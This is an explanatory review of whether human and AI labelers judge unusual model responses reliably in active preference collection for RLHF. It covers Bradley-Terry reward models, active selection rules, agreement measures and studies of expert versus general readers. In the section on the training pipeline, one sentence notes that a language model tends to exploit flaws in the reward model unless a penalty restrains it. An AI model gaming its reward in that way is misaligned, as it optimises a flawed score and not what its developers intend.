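# Do labelers judge unusual model responses reliably? Annotation quality in active preference collection

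## What is active preference collection, and when is a label reliable?

Developers train language models partly on judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Each judgment takes time or money to collect. In active preference collection, an algorithm therefore selects the pairs of responses whose judgments it predicts will be most useful for training, rather than drawing pairs at random. The labeler who gives each judgment may be a person or an AI judge (a second model that compares or scores responses).

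Active preference collection helps only if labelers judge the chosen pairs about as well as they would judge any others. They may not, because a response that a model would learn a lot from is often unlike anything in its training so far, and may well be unfamiliar to the labeler too.

### From a pair of responses to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains to statisticians how developers build a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then learns to imitate good answers written by people. After these two stages, it may still give unhelpful or unsafe responses. Writing ideal answers is slow, and comparing two answers is much easier, so the next stage uses comparisons.

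Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that the president is Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advises the user to check a recent source because political positions change. The labeler prefers GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two responses and the labeler's choice make up one labeled preference pair.

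Developers then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r, for how good the response is. Usually they start from a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a score. Nobody observes r directly, so they need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

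If response A has a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, since only the difference matters. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. A label that contradicts the model's prediction affects the scores more than one that confirms it. In the 73% case, the contradicting label has a weight of 0.73 and the confirming label a weight of 0.27. A wrong label therefore does the most damage when the reward model was right and fairly confident.

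In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because otherwise it tends to find responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and updates the language model directly from the pairs. It relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption and the same labels, so bad labels affect it too.

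### The active loop

In the ordinary version of this process, the set of labeled pairs is fixed before training starts. The active version builds the set in rounds. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe a round in five steps:

1. Generate: several language models (30 in their case) each answer every prompt in a batch.
2. Predict: the current reward model estimates a score for each response, along with how uncertain that estimate is.
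3. Select: a selection rule, the formula that ranks candidate pairs, picks two responses per prompt.
4. Label: a labeler chooses the better of the two.
5. Retrain: the reward model trains on all labels so far, and the next batch begins.

The retraining step matters because the responses change as the model improves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and tried gathering all the labels at the start. The reward model then captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

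The scarcity of labels depends on what people have to judge. In the 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds to judge clips lasting one to two seconds. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 labels at about $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each. Text takes longer to judge. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should use what they remember about a user, paid participants $14 an hour for sessions of about half an hour, with 15 pairs prepared for each person. That comes to roughly 50 cents a pair, including pay for time spent assembling the participant's own material. Labels from specialists cost even more.

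The savings look large at these prices. Melikidze and colleagues found that language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs outperformed models trained on 60,000 random ones. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full set. But an AI judge supplied all the labels, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, so the results don't show whether people would have labeled the chosen pairs as well as the random ones.

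### Accuracy, agreement and bias

Accuracy is how often a label matches a trusted standard, such as a known correct answer. Agreement is how often two labelers give the same label, and self-consistency is how often one labeler gives the same label when shown a pair again. Agreement and self-consistency are easy to measure because they need no standard, but a small calculation shows that neither can substitute for accuracy.

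Suppose two labelers each pick the better response 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. Two labelers who always pick the more familiar response agree on 100% of pairs, but in a batch where the familiar response is better only 40% of the time, they are right on 40%.

The usual refinement of raw agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

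κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeler uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, two labelers who each pick the left-hand response 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Kappa does not correct for errors that labelers share. If the better response appears on the left half the time, and so does the more familiar one, the two pairs of labelers in the example compare as follows.

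| | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of one labeler | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 80% of the time | 68% | 0.36 | 80% | 94% |
| Always pick the familiar response | 100% | 1.00 | 40% | 40% |

The last column shows the difference between noise and bias. Noise is random error, which averages out over many labels. Bias is error in one direction, and adding labels from people who share it only makes the wrong answer seem more certain. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, that experts' similar training can produce high agreement and amplify their shared biases.

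Reward models tolerate noise fairly well. If a fifth of all labels flip at random, a true preference of 73% shows up as 64%, which understates the gap but still ranks the better response first. A bias can reverse the order, but the usual corrections cover only noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed a constant 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless labeler as one who flips a coin. Because both treat errors as random, neither can represent a labeler who leans toward familiar responses.

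Measured agreement on preference pairs varies widely. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, three computer science PhD students labeled 300 pairs and agreed nearly 80% of the time. The AI judges in the same study agreed with one another over 90% of the time, but this doesn't show better judgment, since models with similar training may well share their errors. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for when an AI judge can replace a human labeler, found human agreement below 0.2 on its own scale for most of its datasets of preferences over generated text, compared with 0.87 for a set of image captions. It also notes that without known correct answers, nobody can tell whether an AI judge that passes the test is more accurate than the people it would replace.

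People are not very consistent with themselves either. Ten participants in the memory study judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. By the arithmetic above, we would expect 68% if labelers' choices matched their own settled preferences 80% of the time. The sample is small, and some participants may have changed their minds. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports higher consistency on five repeated questions, with an exact match of 82% and a weighted kappa of 0.69.

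AI judges can be consistent and still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by having each score 300 responses three times on a scale of 0 to 100. They gave identical scores all three times for 97% and 92% of responses, respectively. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human raters (0.28 and 0.34) and were 23 and 10 points too high. The human raters agreed closely with one another, so noise in their ratings is an unlikely explanation. Both models are weak judges by current standards, so these figures should not be applied to better ones. Still, the results are a clear example of bias, which repeated scoring would not have corrected.

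### Three meanings of "unusual"

A response can be unusual because its wording is hard to predict. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response. This product shrinks as a text gets longer, so researchers usually report perplexity, the inverse of the geometric average probability per word. More predictable text has lower perplexity, and an average probability of one in four gives a perplexity of 4.

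A response can also lie outside the labeler's knowledge. Neither "Jacob Zuma" nor "Cyril Ramaphosa" is an unusual name in an answer about South African presidents, but a labeler who does not follow the country's politics cannot tell which is right. That labeler has to go by length, tone, or whether the answer advises checking a recent source. In the PRISM example, they would probably choose the better answer, but the same cues would equally favor a wrong answer written in a confident, polite tone.

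Finally, a response can be far from the reward model's training data. Early in collection, almost all responses are, including ordinary answers to simple questions. Algorithms commonly look for such responses by training several versions of the reward model and checking where their predictions differ. The size of the difference is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more labels can reduce.

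A response can easily have one of these properties without the others. A joke in a regional dialect may be improbable under a language model but clear to a labeler who grew up with the dialect. A wrong drug dosage in fluent prose is predictable text and may resemble hundreds of pairs already in the training set, but most labelers can't check it. Active selection often favors responses that are far from the reward model's training data. This causes trouble for labelers only to the extent that those responses also fall outside what they know or seem strange to them, and the size of that overlap has to be measured.

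### Why a near-tie is a different problem

A near-tie is a pair of responses that are almost equal in quality. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) defines near-ties by a small difference in reward and seeks them out because it treats the most ambiguous pairs as the most informative. The responses need not be unfamiliar; they could be two competent summaries of the same news story. Competent labelers split on near-ties, and they should, because the Bradley-Terry probability is close to 50%. This is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the labels themselves that more data cannot remove. A single "wrong" label does little harm, because the other response was about as good.

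When a response is unfamiliar, a labeler may miss a large difference in quality. A wrong label then does a lot of harm, and collecting more labels from similar people may only converge on the same wrong answer.

Labels alone may not show whether labelers judged a near-tie well or a clear difference badly. In their survey, Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common extension of the Bradley-Terry model that multiplies the reward difference by a reliability factor β, which is higher for labelers whose choices track quality more closely. Under this model, labelers choose the better response 57% of the time when β = 1 and the reward difference is 0.3, and also when β = 0.3 and the difference is 1. Many models of this kind also give each labeler one fixed β, although they point out that a person may be very reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others.

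Labelers in the 2017 experiments could mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them, which removed the pair from the data. Labelers for *TaP* had only a "Tie" button for both cases, and participants in the memory study had only "about the same". Those who could not compare two options therefore had to guess or report a tie, and either response makes the options look nearly tied when they may not be.

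### What a label stands for

All of this takes for granted that there is a better response to find. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say what their labelers' judgments are supposed to represent, and distinguishes three possibilities. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the process described above.)

Labelers may be applying the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to label themselves. OpenAI's researchers took this view in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and counted it against applicants for labeling work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. On this view, a label is wrong if it departs from what the designers want, and the right check is to compare it with the designers' own labels.

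Labelers may instead be giving evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work in this category because it let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". If the evidence is about a fact, such as who is president, agreement among labelers is a useful sign that a label is correct, but they can all be wrong. If it is about community opinion, disagreement is part of what the developers are trying to measure.

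Labelers may instead have authority, meaning that their choice counts because of who they are, for example as a representative sample of the public. Testing their labels against those of the designers or other labelers is then inappropriate. Something similar holds for personal taste. Participants in the memory study judged answers to their own past questions that drew on their own memories, and no outsider could have corrected them about which they preferred. The main thing that still counts as an error in these cases is carelessness. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose to catch it by showing labelers some pairs twice, though a labeler with a consistent bias would pass this check.

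In practice, one label often mixes all of these. For example, GPT-4's answer about South Africa was better on the facts, but whether it should have advised checking a recent source is a matter of taste or company policy. Instructions seldom tell labelers which to weigh, and Coyne suggests that this confusion may explain part of the low agreement among labelers in the field. Coyne proposes collecting separate labels for facts, style and offensiveness, each with its own labelers and checks.

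The choice affects which labels on unusual responses count as errors. A labeler who rejects a correct proof because its approach is unfamiliar has made an error, whatever other labelers think. Rejecting a poem because its meter is unfamiliar is an error if the designers wanted a model that writes adventurous poems, but not if the label records personal taste.

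## Which responses do active selection rules send to labelers?

The selection rule affects how often labelers see near-ties and unfamiliar responses. For two responses A and B, the reward model estimates the difference in reward, g = r_A − r_B, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts g into a probability p that the labeler will pick A. Many rules also use an estimate of how uncertain g is. Rules combine these numbers differently, so they can select very different batches from the same pool of responses.

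### Near-ties

Least-confident sampling picks the pairs for which p is closest to 50%. The usual score is the entropy of the predicted answer, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50%. It falls to 0.84 bits at a reward difference of 1, where p is 73%, and to 0.28 bits at a difference of 3, where p is 95%. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) illustrates the reasoning with a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

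However, p can be close to 50% for two reasons. The reward model may have trained on many similar pairs and learned that the two responses are about equally good. Or it may have trained on nothing similar, and g is near zero only because it lacks evidence. Entropy is the same in both cases, so least-confident sampling sends labelers both near-ties and responses that are new to the model.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* takes account of the difference by putting a confidence interval around g. If the interval extends a distance D on either side of g, the rule picks the pair with the highest value of

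D − |g|

The score, D − |g|, is how far the interval g ± D must shrink on each side before it excludes zero and the algorithm can confidently identify the better response. If a pair has g = 2 and D = 1.5, the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5, the score is −0.5, and the pair needs no label. A pair with g = 0.2 and D = 0.6 has a narrower interval, from −0.4 to 0.8, but it includes zero and the score is 0.4. A rule based only on the interval's width would send the first pair to labelers instead.

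The paper shows how many labels this can save in an artificial case with d pairs that have no features in common. One pair has a small true difference ε, and all the others have a difference of 1. To identify the better response in every pair, a width-only rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while the new rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the width-only rule needs 10,000 labels and the new rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

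The rule saves labels only if the aim is to order every pair correctly, however small the difference in reward. A reward model that misorders two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1 will probably do little harm in training. The rule also uses about half of those 200 labels on the one near-tie, which works if labelers' errors are random but not if labelers tend to choose the worse response. The paper rules out this bias by assuming that the probability of each label depends only on the true difference in reward.

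### Gaps in the training data

Other rules select responses with high epistemic uncertainty. Melikidze and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of small networks that start training from different random points and score the same response. The average score is r and the standard deviation is σ. During training, a penalty keeps each network near its starting point. Without this penalty, the networks could converge on a single solution and give similar scores even to responses unlike any in the training data.

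The ensemble gives each response a plausible range of scores, from r − βσ to r + βσ, where β is a constant that the designers choose. The probability that the labeler picks A over B is highest if A's score is at the top of its range and B's is at the bottom, and lowest in the reverse case. The InfoMax rule picks the pair with the largest gap between these two probabilities. Suppose A scores 1, B scores 0 and β is 1. If σ is 1 for both, the probability ranges from 27% to 95%. If σ is 0.1 for both, it ranges only from 69% to 77%, and InfoMax would not pick the pair.

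D-optimal design, an older method from statistics, covers the space of possible responses more deliberately. Shen and colleagues apply it to the features that a reward model computes for each response just before the final score. If x is the difference between the features of two responses, the rule chooses the batch of pairs with the largest determinant of

Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

The determinant is large if the pairs in the batch differ from one another in many directions. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and only 0.05 when p is 95%, so it favors pairs with an uncertain outcome. Labelers therefore tend to get two responses that differ a lot in content but not much in predicted quality.

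Which responses an active selection rule picks depends on the pool it draws from. Melikidze and colleagues used responses from models of 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, and InfoMax selected a disproportionate number from the smaller, older models. They argue that large recent models almost always score near the maximum, whereas small models' scores are hard to predict because they sometimes answer well and often fail. In this pool, the responses with the most epistemic uncertainty seem to have been erratic ones from weak models. Original answers from strong models might cause quite different problems for labelers, but this experiment contained few pairs that would show it.

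### High scores and large differences

Some rules come from the study of bandits, problems in which an algorithm must find the best of several options in as few trials as possible. These rules favor responses that are good or might turn out to be good. An upper confidence bound rule ranks responses by r + βσ, the top of the plausible range. Thompson sampling draws a random score for each response from its range and picks the response with the highest score. A response with a range of 0 to 4 can rank above one with a range of 2.8 to 3.2, even though its average is lower. Double Thompson Sampling gets a pair by repeating the draw until a different response scores highest. MaxMinLCB, a related rule, picks the response with the best worst-case chance against any rival, then pairs it with the rival that has the best chance of beating it.

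The last group of rules picks pairs with a large difference in quality. The simplest, maximum difference, picks the pair with the largest |g|. Melikidze and colleagues propose two versions that allow for uncertainty. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) pairs the response that scores highest in one random draw with the response that scores lowest in another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest best-case probability that one response beats the other. That probability can be high because the average scores are far apart or because the scores are very uncertain. With β at 1, two responses whose averages differ by 3 with no uncertainty have the same best-case difference as two with equal averages and a σ of 1.5 each.

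The AI judge in the same study scored the responses that each rule selected, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Rule | Favors | Better response | Worse response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Nothing in particular | 4.5 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| InfoMax | Uncertain scores | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | High or uncertain scores | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its closest rival | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
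| DRTS | One high and one low score | 4.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest best-case difference | 4.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The bandit rules produced near-ties between two strong answers, although their formulas do not require near-ties. InfoMax also halved the average score difference compared with random choice. Its batches may therefore present labelers with both difficulties, since the responses are unusual for the reward model and also close in quality. Alternatively, the AI judge may have failed to detect real differences between erratic responses, which would also make their scores close.

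DRTS and DeltaUCB seem to give labelers much easier comparisons. Melikidze and colleagues argue that labels are less noisy when two responses differ greatly in quality than when both are strong. This is plausible when the worse response is garbled or ignores the question, as often happens with very small models. It is less clearly true when the worse response is fluent but wrong on a point the labeler cannot check. The large differences in quality also depended on having weak models in the pool, and results became substantially worse when only the 15 largest models supplied responses. A developer who compares only strong models would probably find fewer obvious failures.

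### Subtracting the labeler's own uncertainty

None of the rules so far estimates whether the labeler will be able to answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, address this for robots that learn a person's preferences by showing two movements and asking which is better. They start from volume removal, a popular rule that picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most candidate reward functions. They prove that a question with two identical options is optimal under this rule, although the answer reveals nothing. Nearly identical options score almost as well. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give the example of a self-driving car that has learned only that its owner wants to merge at between 20 and 30 mph. It would ask whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, which few people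 could answer.

Their replacement is information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward function. They rewrite it as a difference between two entropies:

information gain = H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)]

Here w is a candidate reward function, and E_w is an average over the candidates, weighted by how plausible they are. The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about which response the labeler will pick. The second is the uncertainty the labeler would have, given what they want.

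Suppose that only two reward functions remain plausible, each with a probability of 50%, and that there are two pairs to choose from.

- **Two competent summaries of the same story.** Both reward functions score the summaries equally, so the labeler would guess whichever function is right. The algorithm's uncertainty is 1 bit and the labeler's is also 1 bit, which leaves a gain of 0 bits.
- **A brief answer and a thorough one.** One reward function strongly favors the brief answer and the other strongly favors the thorough one. The algorithm's uncertainty is again 1 bit. But the labeler knows which they prefer and would pick it almost every time, so their uncertainty is close to 0 and the gain is close to 1 bit.

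Least-confident sampling gives these two pairs the same score because p is 50% for both. Information gain gives them different scores, and the gap grows with the difference in quality that the labeler would perceive. If the two reward functions score the responses 1 apart, in opposite directions, the labeler's uncertainty is 0.84 bits and the gain is only 0.16 bits. If they score them 3 apart, the gain is 0.72 bits. This rule gives its highest scores to pairs that differ greatly in quality when the algorithm cannot yet predict which response is better.

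Bıyık and colleagues tested the information-gain rule with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task in random order, half chosen by this rule and half by a comparison rule. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks, and in the simulated tasks they reported less often that they could not tell the options apart. They also preferred the behavior that the robot learned from those questions, which suggests that their answers were more useful. But the study counted wrong answers only for simulated users, whose errors came from the same formula that the rule uses to predict them, so it could not test whether people make mistakes where the formula predicts they will.

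### When labelers miss a large difference

The second term of the decomposition requires a model of the labeler. Bıyık and colleagues use the standard one, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry formula. In this formula, the chance of an error depends only on the difference in reward. At a difference of 3, the formula predicts that a labeler picks the worse response 5% of the time, whether the responses are ordinary or unlike anything the labeler has seen. Information gain therefore screens out near-ties, but not pairs with a large true difference that the labeler cannot see.

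A labeler might compare two proofs of the same theorem, one of which uses a method they have never seen. Half of the plausible reward functions score the unusual proof 3 points higher than the other, and half score it 3 points lower. The rule predicts that the labeler will be right 95% of the time, for an expected gain of 0.72 bits. If the labeler is right only 60% of the time, whichever proof is better, the label provides 1 − H(0.6), or 0.03 bits, which is about one twenty-fifth of the expected gain.

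The error also carries over into training, because the algorithm weights each label as if it were 95% reliable. Starting from even odds, one label for the conventional proof moves the odds to about 20 to 1 in its favor, and a second matching label moves them to about 400 to 1. If labelers pick the conventional proof regardless of which proof is correct, their labels contain no information about correctness, but the algorithm will soon assign the conventional proof a probability close to 1.

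Pairs that score high under an active selection rule may well also carry a high risk of labeling error. Plausible reward functions often disagree most about unfamiliar responses, and information gain is high when some of them strongly favor one response and others strongly favor the other. A rule that avoids near-ties also leaves more labels for other pairs, some of which will contain unfamiliar responses.

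Bıyık and colleagues offer an "about equal" button in some of their simulations, but the extended choice formula also depends only on the difference in reward. With their settings, the predicted chance that a labeler presses the button is 46% when the options have equal rewards and 10% when the rewards differ by 3. If a labeler pressed it because they couldn't judge the unfamiliar proof, the algorithm would treat that as evidence that the two options are about equally good.

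The assumption probably did little harm in the original setting. Participants could watch a whole movement in a short clip and judge it by their own preferences, so they had little to miss. But a long text may be better or worse because of a single step that the labeler cannot check. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the human. The decomposition would work with a model in which errors also depend on familiarity, provided that someone could estimate the strength of that effect. They also show how to subtract a penalty from any question's score, which they use to favor options that differ mainly in one respect. A designer could penalize unfamiliar responses in the same way.

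### Does model uncertainty coincide with human disagreement?

All of these rules would be more worrying if people also tended to disagree about the items a model is uncertain about. Two studies from 2026 measured this overlap, though for classification tasks rather than preference pairs.

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight image classifiers from three families and compared their uncertainty with the spread of human votes on two test sets. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles, with votes from 51 people. FER+ has 3,572 photographs of faces, for which up to 10 people named the emotion. The correlation between a single model's uncertainty and the spread of votes was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+, where 1 would mean that both rank the images identically. Averaging the uncertainty of all eight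 models raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.36 and 0.57.

The paper concludes that model uncertainty is an unreliable guide to human ambiguity. It emphasizes the images on which all eight models agreed but people did not, which made up 50% of the object images and 33% of the faces. The 50% figure makes human disagreement look greater than it was, because one dissenting vote out of 51 counts as disagreement. Average disagreement on the object images was about what two dissenting votes would produce.

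The reverse question, whether people disagree when models are uncertain, matters more for active selection. Singh and Pakrashi report counts that allow a direct comparison.

| | People disagreed, when the models agreed | People disagreed, when the models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10H) | 60% | 85% |
| Faces (FER+) | 59% | 88% |

An algorithm that sent people only the images on which the models disagreed would thus raise the share of contested images from 64% to 85% for objects and from 72% to 88% for faces. The batch that labelers receive can therefore change clearly even when the correlation over all images is weak. More disagreement does not necessarily mean lower accuracy, however, and comparing two long responses is a different task from naming the animal in a picture.

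Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, separated the two kinds of uncertainty for text. Their data, GoEmotions, consists of Reddit comments, each labeled with emotions by three to five people. They trained 30 slightly different versions of a classifier and measured aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy of the versions' individual predictions. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the combined prediction minus that average. The calculation is the same as for information gain, with the 30 versions in place of the candidate reward functions.

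If the decomposition works, aleatoric uncertainty should be higher for emotions that people disagree about more. Across 23 emotions, the two were moderately correlated, at 0.49 when the classifier learned from the full spread of votes and 0.56 when it learned from majority votes. On a separate test set, the correlations fell to 0.34 and 0.42. An ordinary ensemble of five classifiers did worse, with 0.29 and 0.36 on the first set. With so few emotions, these estimates are very imprecise, and the 95% interval around 0.49 runs from 0.10 to 0.78. The comparison is also between emotions, so it cannot show whether the method identifies the individual comments that people would disagree about. A selection rule would need to identify those comments to subtract the labeler's uncertainty correctly.

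Inoshita and Ueno then used the epistemic part to choose comments for labeling, 500 at a time for 20 rounds. The resulting classifiers labeled 30%, 8% and 20% of comments correctly in three runs, compared with about 46% for both least-confident sampling and random choice. The labels already existed, so the strain of judging difficult comments cannot explain the gap. Inoshita and Ueno attribute it to the rule's focus on rare emotions and expect a version that enforces variety within each batch to do better. If they are right, subtracting expected labeler disagreement left batches dominated by rare emotions.

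## Do people judge unusual responses less accurately than ordinary ones?

There is little direct evidence either way. Researchers have measured how often people agree about difficult items, how long they take and how confident they feel, but seldom whether they are right. Most of the items were difficult for more than one reason, which makes it hard to separate the effect of unfamiliar responses from the effect of responses that are nearly equal in quality.

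### Movements that looked random

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few experiments that follow human labels through every round of active collection. People compared short videos of a simulated two-legged figure, which learned from their comparisons to stand, walk or run. In each of ten rounds, the algorithm picked 200 pairs of videos on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed strongly, and 50 people judged each pair. They could prefer either video, call the two equal or say they could not tell. The majority answer became the label.

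For comparison, a program labeled pairs using the simulator's scoring formula for each task. These synthetic labels were correct by definition, because the same formula measured the figure's performance. In the first round, the figure had received no information about any task and its movements looked mostly random, but human labels still led to better performance than synthetic ones. After the last round, when the movements were much closer to the target, human labels led to worse performance.

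| Task | Human labels, first round | Synthetic labels, first round | Human labels, after last round | Synthetic labels, after last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Each score is a fraction of what the figure achieved at the same stage when it trained on the formula directly. The 1.01 for running therefore means only that the figure did about as well after one round as it did in the reference training, and it may not have been able to run yet.

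These results suggest that strange behavior was not harder to judge. However, in the first round, the majority label matched the formula's on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Labelers also agreed poorly with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labelers) of about 0.1. Some of the mismatches were ties, which the formula never gave, however small the difference between two movements. "About equal" is a sensible answer if neither figure is really running, and Metcalf and colleagues think these ties explain why human labels worked better at this stage.

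By the last round, kappa had risen to 0.45, but the human labels had become the worse guide. The paper argues that people struggle to compare movements that are all close to the target, but it also takes the higher agreement as a sign that the comparisons had become easier. These claims are hard to reconcile. People may have agreed with each other but disagreed with the formula. The figure that learned to "walk" from human labels actually ran, with both feet off the ground at once. Selecting pairs for agreement did not help much either. After one round, training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave scores of 0.55, 0.56 and 1.08 for the three tasks, compared with 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for 100 random pairs.

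The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. The first-round pairs were strange, but many were also near-ties because neither figure was doing the task. Few pairs were both strange and clearly different in quality, and those matter most here. The reward models also hadn't been trained on any labels yet, so their disagreement was probably a poor guide to which pairs were informative. And although the labelers had never watched these movements before, they needed no training to see whether a figure had fallen over.

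### Trained writers and general readers

Judging literary prose takes more background. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had writers from leading US creative writing programs and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long superseded. Readers saw one human and one AI passage, unlabeled, and chose the one that was better written or closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

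| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on style (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Chose the AI passage for style | 29% | 51% |
| Agreement on quality (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Chose the AI passage for quality | 27% | 57% |

The percentages follow from the paper's odds ratios, which are 0.16 and 1.06 for style and 0.13 and 1.82 for quality. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so the preferences look stronger as ratios than as percentages.

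However, both groups preferred the AI passages when Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one model per author. Trained writers chose the AI passages 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality, while general readers chose them 80% of the time for style and 70% for quality. Agreement among general readers stayed low, at 0.26 for style and 0.12 for quality.

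Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, found an even sharper split between expert and non-expert ratings. They asked 60 people and 60 language models for five-sentence stories, each built around three given words such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience rated the stories for creativity on a five-point scale, averaging 3.58 for human stories and 2.33 for AI stories. Each story also received five non-expert ratings, which averaged 2.45 for human stories and 3.65 for AI stories.

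This study also comes closest to sorting human judgments by how unusual the text is. Ismayilzada and colleagues measured how much each story differed in meaning from the others written for the same three words. Experts rated the more unusual stories as more creative (a regression coefficient of 0.56), while non-experts rated them as less creative (−0.32). But people wrote a disproportionate share of the unusual stories, so the coefficients may partly reflect other differences between human and AI writing. The coefficients also measure only how ratings change with unusualness, and without an answer key, we can't tell whose ratings were right.

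### Error or taste?

Low agreement among general readers could mean that they judged badly or that they like different things. Chakrabarty and colleagues favor the second explanation. They expected less agreement from this group because its tastes are diverse, and they describe its choices as a distinct pattern of preference.

Random error alone does not fit the numbers. Suppose that general readers shared the trained writers' standard and departed from it only by chance. When choices split about evenly between the two options, kappa is then

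κ = (2a − 1)²

where a is the accuracy of a single reader. A kappa of 0.1 gives an accuracy of about 66%. If we correct the trained writers' choices for their own errors in the same way, the human passage was better by their standard in roughly 80% of pairs. General readers would then have chosen the AI passage about 40% of the time (0.2 × 0.66 + 0.8 × 0.34). They actually chose it 51% of the time for style and 57% for quality, so they must have leaned toward the AI passages for some other reason.

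That reason could be a taste or a bias. Raters of the short stories also guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. Experts were right 94% of the time and non-experts 81%, so non-experts could usually tell the two kinds of story apart. They still rated the AI stories as more creative, which looks more like a different standard than a failure to notice differences. The experts' ratings may also be biased, since people who recognize AI writing may mark it down for being AI-written.

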